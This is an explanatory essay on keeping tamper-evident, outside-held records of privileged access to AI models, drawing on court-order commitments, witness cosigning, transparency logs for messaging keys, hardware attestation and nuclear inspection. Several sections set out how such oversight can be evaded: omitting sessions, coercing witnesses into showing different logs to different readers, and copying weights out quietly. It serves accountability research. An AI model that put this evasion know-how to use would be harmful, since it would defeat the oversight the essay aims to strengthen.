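In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues designed a system that lets judges, investigators and companies account publicly for court-ordered surveillance while the contents of each order stay secret. They were responding to a judge's proposal that courts publish a cover sheet with basic facts about each sealed case.

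When a judge signs a secret order, the court publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A simple version is

C = H(order, r),

where H is a hash function and r is a long random number that the judge keeps. Nobody can work out the order from C, and r prevents anyone from guessing likely orders and hashing them to see which one matches. When the secrecy ends, the judge reveals the order and r, and anyone can check that they produce C. The judge can't substitute a milder order, because it would give a different hash.

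The agency and the company also publish commitments. They can add a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A company might prove that it handed over data on no more accounts than the order allowed.

The system also produces totals without revealing any individual judge's figures. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which several servers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. Suppose judge A has issued 7 secret orders and judge B has issued 12. Each judge splits their number into three random-looking shares that add up to it when only the last two digits of the sum are kept, then sends one share to each of three servers.

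| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 31 | 52 | 24 | 07 |
| Judge B | 85 | 40 | 87 | 12 |
| Total, last two digits | 16 | 92 | 11 | 19 |

Each server publishes only its total, and the three totals add up to 19, the correct number of orders. The numbers one server receives, 31 and 85, don't reveal how many orders either judge issued. Frankle and colleagues designed a more robust version for the American courts, in which judges send shares to servers run by the twelve regional circuits. Their tests suggested it would be fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

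Applied to AI, the system would give an outsider evidence to check against a self-run log, which otherwise has no such check. If a judge ordered a developer to give an agency an unguarded model, the court's commitment would exist whether or not the developer logged the session. If courts had published commitments to 14 such orders and the developer had accounted for only 11, somebody would have to explain the other three. If the developer had accounted for more sessions than the courts had ordered, the question would be who had authorised the rest.

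Judges would have to publish a commitment for every secret order, including embarrassing ones, and keep the order and its random number safe for years. The courts would have to run the servers. Companies would have to publish a commitment for each demand they received, which today's gag rules could forbid, since companies may report the number of national security demands only in ranges. Because there are few frontier developers, a report that one of five had received one order this month might be enough to warn a target, whereas a total drawn from hundreds of judges reveals little about any one case. Publishing later, or counting AI access together with other kinds of surveillance, would reduce that risk but make the reports less detailed.

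The commitments cover only demands that somebody enters into the system. If the judge, the agency and the company all leave an order out, no discrepancy appears. A national security letter doesn't need a judge, so only the FBI and the company could commit to it. If a president's aide phones a chief executive to ask for a favour, or uses a model on a classified network, there is no order for a court to commit to.

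## Putting the log in outside hands

Custody is control over records that already exist. A company with custody of its log can edit an entry or destroy the whole log if its chief executive regrets a recorded session or an official complains about one. Developers can hand some or all of that control to an outside party.

At a minimum, the developer still runs the log but sends each signed root to outsiders, whose copies can expose a later change to an old entry. Because a root is only a hash, outsiders can't recover any of the log if the developer wipes its servers, though they can prove that it existed.

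A stricter arrangement requires countersignatures from witnesses, outside parties that sign a log's current state only after checking that nothing earlier was changed. Readers reject any state that too few witnesses have signed. This makes it hard for the developer to show a regulator one log and the board another, since an honest witness will sign only one of them.

The developer can also have an outside firm run the log. The developer sends each entry to the firm, which stores the entries, builds the Merkle tree and signs the roots. An investigator with a court order can then get the log from the firm even if the developer refuses to cooperate. Witnesses are still useful, because the firm might misbehave too.

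| What the developer does | Outsiders hold copies of roots | Witnesses countersign roots | An outside firm runs the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits an old entry | Outsiders notice if they compare roots | Honest witnesses refuse to sign | Needs the firm's help |
| Shows readers different versions | Readers notice if they compare roots | Needs corrupt witnesses | Needs the firm's help |
| Destroys the entries | Outsiders notice, but the entries are gone | Outsiders notice, but the entries are gone | The firm still has them |
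| Never logs a session | Nobody notices | Nobody notices | Nobody notices |

The last row is the same throughout because outside custody can protect only entries the developer has written. If the developer never logs the 1:10 a.m. session, the witnesses can truthfully confirm that today's log extends yesterday's, and the outside firm can store everything it receives, but the session will still be missing.

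### How Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's keys

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the recipient can read them, but the sender's phone gets the recipient's public key from WhatsApp's server. If the server gave Joe a spy's key instead of Alice's, the spy could read what Joe wrote to Alice. Without an outside check, users would have to trust WhatsApp to supply the right keys, much as outsiders have to trust an AI developer to keep an accurate access log.

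WhatsApp therefore keeps a log of its users' keys, and Cloudflare has audited it since September 2024. Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, explain the procedure. WhatsApp regularly adds new and changed keys to a tree of hashes. Each new version of the tree is called an epoch, and has a number and a root. WhatsApp sends these to Cloudflare, which does two things:

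1. It checks that the number follows the last one and that the root is new, then signs the epoch with a timestamp. According to Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor*, nobody can publish the same epoch twice.
2. Later, it downloads the changes and recomputes the tree, to confirm that the new version is a valid extension of the old one.

Recomputing takes a lot of processing, so Cloudflare signs before it finishes checking. One new root every hour could be enough for an access log, and that would leave time to check before signing.

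Cloudflare sees only hashes, not names, phone numbers or keys. Anyone can repeat its checks with a free program. In February 2026, Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) introduced a public dashboard that shows the state of the WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger logs.

The audits have so far found breakdowns but no tampering. In *Auditing Key Transparency*, a 2025 talk, Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, who work for Cloudflare and WhatsApp, reported that neither the log nor the auditor had been corrupted. WhatsApp is supposed to publish an epoch every 30 seconds. When it failed to, the backlog made the proofs six times as large, more than Cloudflare had planned for. The absence of tampering is encouraging, though the two companies reported it themselves.

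An auditor of this kind also can't tell whether an entry is true. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) explains this for a similar log that the messaging service Signal launched in August 2026. If someone adds a false key for Alice in the proper way, the auditors see an ordinary update. Alice's phone has her real key, so the Signal app regularly checks its user's entries.

An AI developer's employees could check the log entries under their names in the same way, and catch the company if it attributed someone else's session to them. But someone who wants a session hidden won't report that its entry is missing.

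According to the security firm Trail of Bits (2026), Signal's app requires signatures from three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits itself. Each must have endorsed the log within the past seven days, so a malicious server could maintain two versions for at most a week before users saw warnings. Trail of Bits wrote its auditing program from scratch, which makes it less likely that one bug would compromise all three audits. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* notes that Cloudflare now audits the two largest encrypted messengers, and that Trail of Bits is the safeguard if Cloudflare becomes untrustworthy.

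Trail of Bits says that nobody, including Signal, pays it for this work. Cloudflare's announcement and documentation of the WhatsApp audits don't mention a fee. Galicer and colleagues said such logs had few auditors because few people have the expertise, the designs differ, and a log of WhatsApp's size is expensive to check. An access log would be tiny by comparison, so an auditor could probably afford to check it for free.

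In the WhatsApp arrangement, Cloudflare lets a log's owner disable it if its contents are corrupted or lost, and Galicer and colleagues list starting a new log from scratch as one possible remedy. This is reasonable for phone keys, because users mostly need the current ones. It would be dangerous for an access log, because an AI developer could use the same procedure to get rid of an awkward history. Whoever has custody of an access log should therefore keep any disabled log and accept a new one only with a public explanation.

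### A record of Meta's AI software

WhatsApp users can have an AI model summarise their messages. The model runs on Meta's servers inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that even Meta's administrators are not supposed to be able to read. The user's phone has to check that the software inside is the version Meta has declared, not one that copies messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last revised on 20 October 2026, explains how it does this.

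Before Meta deploys new software, it archives a copy for researchers and sends a hash of it to Cloudflare. Cloudflare records the hash and the time, and returns a signature. When a phone connects, the server's processor signs a statement of what software it has loaded, and the phone sends messages only if Cloudflare's signature covers that software. Meta could still submit a malicious version, but its hash would be in Cloudflare's records, and researchers could ask for the matching software.

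Here an outside firm keeps a log of what an AI developer runs, which is closer to an access log than anything in CT. Cloudflare's log is weaker than a CT log in one respect, because readers have to trust Cloudflare not to alter it. A footnote in Meta's paper describes the record as "a simple log maintained by a third party" rather than a Merkle tree, so readers can't demand a consistency proof.

Meta also keeps the models and system prompts private, though eligible researchers can inspect the software. The record can show that Meta introduced a new system prompt on a certain day, but not what was in it. An investigator would need Meta to hand over the prompt, and could then check it against the hash.

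NCC Group, a security firm that Meta hired, spent 115 person-days reviewing the system. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, of which Meta had fixed 16 by the end. One of these was that nothing checked how old a logged version was, so an attacker could have kept using software with known security holes. In a separate review, Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not rebuild the software images exactly, and rated the problem high severity. Without an exact rebuild, it is hard to confirm that a hash in the log belongs to the code Meta has shown researchers.

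Bakos Lang and colleagues also looked at Cloudflare's reasons to do its job properly. Its contractual duties are to Meta, not to WhatsApp's users, so if it helped Meta deceive them, the main penalty would be damage to its reputation. That may be enough for a company whose business depends on trust. For an access log, a better contract would let a regulator or another outsider enforce the log operator's duties and prevent the developer from quietly ending the arrangement.

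### Witnesses and coerced signatures

Cloudflare is a single company, and a government could put pressure on it as well as on Meta. Computer scientists at Yale and the Swiss university EPFL designed witness cosigning with this kind of pressure in mind. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) observed in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that an attacker could defeat Certificate Transparency by stealing the keys of one certificate authority and two logs, or by coercing signatures from them. They also worried that governments might force a software company to sign a doctored update for particular users.

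Under their proposal, a log operator or other authority publishes a list of witnesses along with its own key. It sends each statement to the witnesses before issuing it, and users' software rejects any statement that lacks enough countersignatures. To fool a user secretly, an attacker has to control enough witnesses to supply those countersignatures. Otherwise, the attacker must show the false statement to an honest witness, who can publish it. This risk deters the attacker even if the witness doesn't know whether the statement is true.

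The countersignatures are attached to the statement, so a user can check them even if an attacker controls her internet connection. Syta and colleagues combined signatures from over 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds, into a result roughly as short as a single signature. Adding the scheme to a CT log server required changing 315 lines of code. The cryptography would be no obstacle for an access log with a few dozen witnesses.

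Syta and colleagues compare the scheme to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. An authority that can't issue a valid statement alone is less worth coercing. If an official asked an AI developer to rewrite its log, the developer could truthfully reply that the witnesses would refuse to sign the new version. That reply works only if the official can't also coerce the witnesses. Users of the anonymity network Tor relied on a majority of nine directory servers, and Syta and colleagues doubted that this was enough protection against powerful states.

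Today's witness networks are much smaller than the ones Syta and colleagues imagined, which had thousands of members. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, purpose-built machines that trusted custodians look after. The devices will witness almost any log, because they check only that it has grown, not what it contains. But one team at Google, TrustFabric, operates them all, so transparency.dev counts them as a single "reputational unit". If somebody coerces or corrupts that team, 15 signatures from these devices provide little more assurance than one.

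Many of the other witnesses were still for testing. In April 2026, Google ran its staging witness on a best-effort basis and was still preparing one for production use. On its Certificate Transparency page, IPng Networks promises to support a testing witness until December 2029. According to *The Navigli Staging Witness*, by Geomys, no one is paged if the company's staging witness fails, and the witness shares a machine with its production CT logs.

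Readers can also compare roots without relying on witnesses. Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026), in *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, warn that a small group of auditors "can be pressured, compromised, or fail to audit continuously". They propose a form of gossip in which messaging apps attach the log's state to some ordinary encrypted messages. In a simulation of 12,000 users, a fifth of whom took part, this exposed a second version of the log within about five minutes. An access log has too few readers for this to work on its own, but a director, a regulator and an outside evaluator could easily compare roots whenever they met.

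### How many witnesses a government needs

Suppose an access log has nine witnesses, and readers accept any root that six of them have signed. To get two conflicting versions accepted, the developer needs six signatures on each, or twelve in all. With only nine witnesses, at least three must sign both versions, which an honest witness never does.

With m witnesses and k required signatures, the number of corrupt witnesses needed is at least

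2k − m.

For m = 9 and k = 6, this is 12 − 9 = 3. Three corrupt witnesses are also enough, because the developer can show one version to three honest witnesses and the other version to the other three. The corrupt witnesses sign both, so each version gets six signatures.

Suppose four of the nine witnesses are under one government, and the log contains a session by a president's aide that the White House wants to hide from a congressional committee. If officials can make the developer prepare a second version without the session and make the four witnesses sign both versions, each version needs only two more signatures. The five honest witnesses can supply these without knowing that there are two versions, so the officials don't need any witness abroad to collude.

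The trick must be ready before all the honest witnesses have seen the entry. Once all nine witnesses have signed a root that covers the session, the five honest ones will refuse to sign a version that omits the session, and the government will have only its own four signatures. Witnesses should therefore receive every root as soon as the developer signs it, and readers should ask for all nine signatures even though they accept six.

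Requiring more signatures also helps, but it makes the log stall more often. The last column below assumes that each witness is offline 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required from nine witnesses | Corrupt witnesses needed for two versions | Offline witnesses the log can tolerate | Share of time without enough signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.06% |
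| 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 37% |

If readers require seven signatures, the government's four witnesses can no longer get two versions of the log accepted. They can still stop the log by refusing to sign, because only five witnesses would remain. If readers required only five signatures, the four could not stop the log, but a single corrupt witness could be enough to get two versions accepted. No threshold protects a group of nine against both problems when four of its witnesses may be corrupt.

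In general, a log needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses to prevent f corrupt ones from either supporting a second version or stopping the log, a bound that Syta and colleagues also cite. For f = 4, that means thirteen witnesses and nine required signatures. It may be easier to keep nine witnesses and let no government have more than two of them. With six signatures required, two corrupt witnesses could do neither. Governments that cooperate closely would have to share a single limit of two, and a witness that rents its servers in another country should count towards both countries' limits.

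When a log stalls, the developer must either suspend privileged access or continue without countersignatures. Suspending access would let a few volunteers with unreliable servers interrupt research, while continuing would give a dishonest developer a standing excuse for unsigned roots. A grace period of about a day seems a fair compromise, since CT allows its log operators a similar delay and Signal tolerates a week.

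### Who should have custody

The choice of outsider depends on whether it will be a witness or a log operator. A witness needs only roots and proofs, which are made of hashes, while a log operator stores the entries themselves. An entry may show that a company is testing a biology filter on 512 chips, or that an intelligence agency is using an unguarded model. The judgements in this table are rough because we have no record of any of these bodies keeping such a log.

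| Candidate | Independence from the developer | Independence from its government | Confidentiality | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Good, except when a scandal would hurt the whole industry | Weak if both are in one country | Poor for entries | Good while it prospers |
| Foundation | Depends on its donors | Depends on where it is | Good | Depends on its endowment |
| University | Fair, if it takes little money from developers | Fair | Fair | The university lasts, but the project may not |
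| Regulator | Good | Poor | Good | Good, but subject to politics |
| Foreign body | Good | Good | The home government may object | Good, unless an order cuts it off |

Rival developers would make good witnesses, because each would be glad to expose another's false log. Certificate Transparency already relies to some extent on competing certificate authorities. But no developer would send its entries to a rival. Even a signed root usually comes with the number of entries, which could show a rival when the developer was busy, though the developer could disguise this by adding dummy entries at random. Rivals also share interests, such as avoiding stricter regulation, and four American developers had contracts with the Pentagon.

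A foundation looks like the best candidate to run the log. It can have a charter that forbids other dealings with AI developers, and staff who are used to handling confidential material. Let's Encrypt shows that a non-profit can run logs while one of its sponsors, Google, runs competing ones. The foundation should start with an endowment, because a developer that paid every year could threaten to stop.

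Universities have the technical skill to run the log but are better suited to being witnesses. Their researchers want to publish, students leave, and projects often end when their grants do. Many universities also depend on government funding, and some on gifts from technology companies.

A regulator can punish the developer for what it finds, which no other custodian here can do, and the law can bind its staff to secrecy. It is a good custodian when the suspect is an engineer or a chief executive, but a poor one when the misuse favours the government, for the reasons Dillingham and colleagues gave. A state agency in California or the EU's AI Office would be more independent of the White House than a federal agency.

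A foreign body offers the best protection against orders from the developer's own government. But that government would have good reason to object to sending entries about its military work abroad, and it could order the developer to stop. It would have much less reason to object to sending hashes of the entries. The foreign body's own government might also want to read the entries or put pressure on the body.

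Commercial firms have done most of this work so far, but they have customers they don't want to lose. On 11 August 2026, the day before it announced its work for Signal, Cloudflare announced a FedRAMP High security authorisation for its services to the US government. The government could put pressure on Cloudflare by threatening that business, though this doesn't make Cloudflare dishonest.

These strengths can be combined. A foundation could store the encrypted entries, while nine witnesses of different kinds, no more than two of them under any one government, countersigned the roots. Several parties, such as a regulator, a university and a court-appointed lawyer, could each hold part of the decryption key, so that no single party could read the log and the developer could not prevent it from being read. Confidentiality would then depend less on the foundation's staff.

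The log would also have to last. Twenty years passed between the introduction of Horizon and the judgment that exposed its faults, far longer than any of the witnesses above has promised to operate. CT operators can cheaply preserve a log after closing it. When Geomys shut one down in January 2026, it made the archive available for anyone to download and share (Valsorda, 2026, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). Certificates are already public, so this exposes nothing private. The encrypted entries of an access log could also go to several archives, but somebody would have to keep the pieces of the key just as long, and computers twenty years from now might be able to break today's encryption.

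## Recording access where the developer cannot leave it out

Witnesses and outside log operators can protect a record only after capture, the step at which an event becomes a record. In Certificate Transparency, browsers force capture by rejecting certificates without signed certificate timestamps, but an AI model works just as well with logging off.

It is harder to give an outside party the job of recording access than the job of keeping the log. A witness can compare hashes without entering the developer's buildings, but no calculation can show whether a log matches what happened on a machine. For that, a person or device outside the developer's control must be able to observe the session. This observer could be the company that owns the computers, a security chip inside them, a service that the model contacts, or an inspector's own equipment.

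### What a cloud company can record

Many developers run their models on rented computers, and the companies that own the computers keep records for their own purposes. These include billing, managing resources and checking that customers get the service they paid for, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI. The study also assesses what else these companies could find out about a customer's work. The table applies its findings to an access log.

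| Question about a session | Can the cloud company answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which customer had the machines, and when? | Yes, from existing records |
| How much computing did a large job use? | Yes, by several methods |
| Was a large job training a model or running one? | Probably |
| Which employee was using the model? | Usually not, because customers manage their own users |
| Were the safeguards off, and what did the employee ask? | Not without looking at the customer's code or data |

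Suppose the chief executive's night session ran on rented machines. The cloud company's records would show that the developer had those machines from 1:10 to 4:10 a.m., but the developer probably has them every night. The bill might not change either. Anthropic, for example, has committed to pay Google at least about $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). If a developer rented 500,000 chips, a three-hour session on 512 of them would account for about 0.013% of that day's computing.

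These records are more useful as a total to check the developer's log against. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a similar check for training runs, in which the developer reports how much computing it used and the cloud company compares the report with its own figures. For an access log, an auditor could ask the developer to account for every chip-hour it rented in March. The developer could then no longer just omit the night session. Somebody would have to enter those hours as something else, creating a false record that an investigator might later disprove. But a small session would be easy to hide under a label like "maintenance".

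The check also has to cover every supplier. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes software that Anthropic uses to distribute its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. No single company hosting that work could add up the total alone.

Those companies also have a financial interest in what the records show. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%. The shares carry no votes, so neither can direct the company. But Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion at the offering price, and a scandal that lowered the price by a tenth would cost it $16 billion. Microsoft bought shares at the same time. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales. Anthropic's prospectus says that Amazon,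 Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

OpenAI's hosts have similar ties. Microsoft has long been a major investor in OpenAI. Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI two months before its deal with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

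A competitor might want to expose a developer, but probably not if it has $161 billion invested in that developer. The developer also has good reason to limit what a competitor learns. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its cloud suppliers may gain insight into its operations that helps their own AI efforts. Cloud companies therefore seem better suited to answering a court order than to raising an alarm. Their records are still useful to a court because the developer can't delete them.

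This source of evidence disappears when the developer owns the computers. Google and Meta run their models largely in their own data centres, xAI can use SpaceX's, and Amazon and Microsoft host the models they build themselves. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes applying the same rules to companies that use their computers only internally. That would require them to keep records, but a department of the company being checked would be keeping them.

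Anthropic is moving some way in the same direction. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. Under this plan, called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the buildings, the power and the daily operations, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity, so it will still be a tenant. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed that had not yet begun. However, a partner that only operates the building would presumably know how much power the machines draw and who enters, but much less about how Anthropic uses the machines.

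### Releasing a model only to software that logs

A recorder inside the computer could capture far more than the computer's owner can see from outside. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that every action of an AI agent has to pass through. PunkGo records each action in a Merkle tree, typically in under 1.3 milliseconds, and Zhang argues that the record is complete because the agent can't act in any other way. But PunkGo doesn't protect against a person with full administrative rights to the machine, who can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. A developer's server administrators have those rights, and they work for the chief executive.

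Zhang's suggested remedy is to run the recorder inside protected hardware. The best-documented large system of this type is Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a phone decides whether to trust a server:

1. Apple signs all the code that the server is allowed to run and publishes a measurement of it, which is a kind of hash, in an append-only public log.
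2. When the server starts, a security chip loads the signed code. Nobody can add other code while the server is running.
3. The server sends the phone a certificate for its hardware keys and a signed measurement of the software it has loaded. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The phone looks for the measurement in the public log. If it is there, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.
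5. The server answers the request and deletes it.

The phone refuses to send anything to a server whose software isn't in the log, much as in Meta's system for WhatsApp.

Apple designed PCC not to retain users' requests and left out general-purpose logging, but the same mechanism could be used to enforce an access log. The developer would store the model's weights in encrypted form, and an outside party would hold the key. That party would release the key only to a machine whose attestation showed that it was running approved logging software. Before each session, the software would send an entry to an outside log, and it would start the session only after receiving a signed receipt. The key holder could refuse to release the key to any other machine, as a browser in CT can refuse a certificate that lacks proof of submission to a log.

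The arrangement depends on who writes the software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple alone approves the software for PCC, and Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking. Apple promises to publish the program files for every version so that outsiders can examine them, but it may wait until updates are available or 90 days after logging the files, whichever is sooner. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praised the design but warned that how deeply outsiders could review it would depend on what code Apple released. For an access log, 90 days would be long enough for somebody to install a version that skips one account, use it and replace it. The key holder should therefore have the software reviewed before approving it.

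The chip maker has to be honest too, because a chip with a hidden flaw can attest to software it isn't running. At first, Apple designed the PCC chips itself. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centres, using processors from Intel, graphics chips from Nvidia and a security chip from Google. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation now relies on at least two separate suppliers, so one dishonest supplier should not be able to fake it alone. Apple also keeps an append-only list of all the hardware. The extension matters for an access log because Nvidia says the extended system uses its Blackwell chips, which AI developers also use. However, some chip suppliers have a financial interest in an AI developer. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and the chip manufacturer TSMC all bought Anthropic shares in the private placement that accompanied its listing.

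Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might break open a few PCC servers, so it hides users' identities from the equipment that assigns requests. The attacker then can't steer a particular person's request to a compromised server. This defence doesn't work against an executive who wants to avoid the log, because he can choose the server he uses.

Attested machines would also hinder research. PCC has no remote access for administrators and no debugging tools, and nobody can load new code while it runs. Researchers who spend all day fine-tuning models and studying their internals could hardly work like that. Attested machines seem more practical for a fixed model that few people need, such as a finished model without safeguards.

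The most serious weakness is that the developer had the weights first. In PCC, the secret belongs to the user, and her phone doesn't release it until it has checked the server, whereas here it belongs to the developer being checked. Anyone who kept an unencrypted copy from before the key holder took over can run it on any suitable machine. To rule that out, the model would have to be trained on attested machines, and the weights could never leave them in readable form.

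### Receipts from outside services

An AI agent that books a flight or downloads a file has to contact somebody else's computer, and that computer could keep a record of the request. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes Sello, a system in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. He compares it to Apple's network for finding lost objects, in which strangers' phones report the position of a tag that can't report its own.

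Suppose an agent asks an airline's system for a ticket and presents an authorisation token, a signed credential that includes the public key of the agent's owner. The airline checks the token, issues the ticket and writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of the request and reply. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log with witnesses. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to that token and decrypts them. The agent and the company running it can't forge a receipt, because they don't have the airline's key.

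The receipts need little computation or storage. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send the receipt to a public log. Each was under half a kilobyte.

Sello assumes that at least one of the services an agent contacts is honest. If all the services collude with the company running the agent, they can invent a false history. The log can also return ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten will pass every check. Figuera acknowledges both problems, and also that services have no reason to take part. He writes that none had adopted Sello as of 2026.

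Sello protects an agent's owner against the company that runs the agent, so only the owner can read the receipts. In the chief executive's night session, the owner would be the developer or the chief executive himself, so no outsider could read them. An access log would need the extension Figuera outlines, which would also encrypt each receipt for a regulator. Even then, an agent that breaks into a newspaper's email system is unlikely to present a token with its owner's key first. The newspaper's ordinary server records would be better evidence, as Hugging Face's were.

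A session that contacts no outside service produces no receipt. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the most fundamental limitation, because an agent that did nothing and an agent that acted out of view leave the same empty log. He suggests that certain services could send signed signals at regular intervals, so that missing signals would reveal suppression. The company running the agent could block these signals too, and he has only a partial answer to that.

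Purely internal use, such as asking for political advice or fine-tuning a model, leaves no receipts even if nobody suppresses them. Much legitimate work is just as private. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Some of that work involves outside services, but much of it probably gives nobody outside the company anything to sign. The developer's own servers could issue receipts, but the developer would hold the signing keys.

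### Equipment that belongs to the inspector

Nuclear inspectors have long had to record events inside buildings that belong to the party they are inspecting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses its own seals and cameras in plants that the states run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, reports more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

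A simple seal is a metal capsule that closes a wire loop around the lid of a container. Each capsule has a unique pattern of marks inside, which the agency photographs beforehand. An inspector later takes the seal away and compares it with the photograph to see whether anyone has opened or replaced it. Cameras in tamper-evident housings film places where people could move material.

Nuclear inspectors measure material once, then seal it or film it to preserve what they call continuity of knowledge. As long as the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, they can rely on the old measurement. Otherwise they have to measure again, and sometimes that is no longer possible. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich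 uranium.

Iran could stop the recording, but not secretly, whereas a developer can secretly stop its own log. The inspector has to trust her own equipment and her starting count, and she needs a right of entry that the suspect can't quietly withdraw.

Researchers have proposed similar checks for AI data centres, mostly to verify future treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that both sides monitor the fences and the gates that chips pass through, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at missile plants. It estimates this could be ready in under two years. Inspectors would probably also install their own cameras inside, aimed at the chips, to make sure nobody adds, removes or modifies any. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking the building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does,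 and using satellite images to find undeclared data centres.

Some of the equipment isn't available yet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes IAEA-standard cameras as ideal, but says nobody sells them commercially. It names an ordinary security camera as a substitute, but could not confirm that the camera adds the time and place to its recordings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspections are possible now, but that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously.

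States have often refused inspectors entry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead. Remote monitoring can help with data centres too. The draft treaty mentions power, heat and network traffic as clues, but treats cameras, controls on the chips and in-person inspectors as necessary for reasonable assurance. It also cites American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless a government inspector is present, as a domestic precedent for constant supervision.

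These proposals are about chips and forbidden training runs. A camera pointed at a rack of chips can confirm that nobody has replaced them, but it can't show whether someone is using them to serve a customer or to plan a coup. For an access log, cameras and seals would mainly protect other recording equipment, such as the attested machines. An inspector could also seal a machine that stores a model without safeguards, so that anyone who wanted to use the model would have to call the inspector or break the seal. This would suit a model that people need a few times a year, but not one they use every day.

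### An unrestricted copy on separate machines

If the chief executive obtains a readable copy of a model without safeguards, he could run it on machines outside the developer's usual data centres, and he may not need many of them. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a server with eight chips of 180 gigabytes each has 1.44 terabytes of fast memory. Developers don't publish the sizes of their largest models, so he might need several servers, but they could fit in an ordinary office.

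The table separates the copying from the later use, because the two leave different evidence.

| Who or what records | When the copy leaves | When he uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | A large transfer, if it keeps traffic records | The hours and machines, if he rents them |
| Attested hardware | Should block a readable copy, if none existed before | Nothing |
| Outside services | Nothing, unless the copy goes through one | Requests to services that issue receipts |
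| Inspector's equipment | Perhaps the transfer, if she monitors the network | Nothing, unless she finds the machines |

If someone using the model buys the servers and only asks for advice, none of the four methods would record the session. If he rents them, the cloud company would record the rental, possibly under the name of an unfamiliar firm, but not which model he used or what he asked. Receipts would help only if the model contacted a service that issued them.

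Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq. The IAEA regularly checked the material Iraq had declared, but inspectors uncovered a large secret enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. An inspector of AI developers would need comparable powers, and a few servers are much easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

Copying the weights is therefore the best event to record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that jointly monitoring a data centre's network traffic could reduce the risk of someone improperly moving weights. At 10 gigabits a second, a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to send, which should stand out if the monitoring equipment belongs to someone other than the developer. But a thief could send the weights slowly over several weeks, or carry them out on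 a pocket-sized drive. Attested machines would make both much harder by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere outside those machines. This protection has to be in place before training produces the weights, because equipment installed afterwards can't show whether someone already has a copy.
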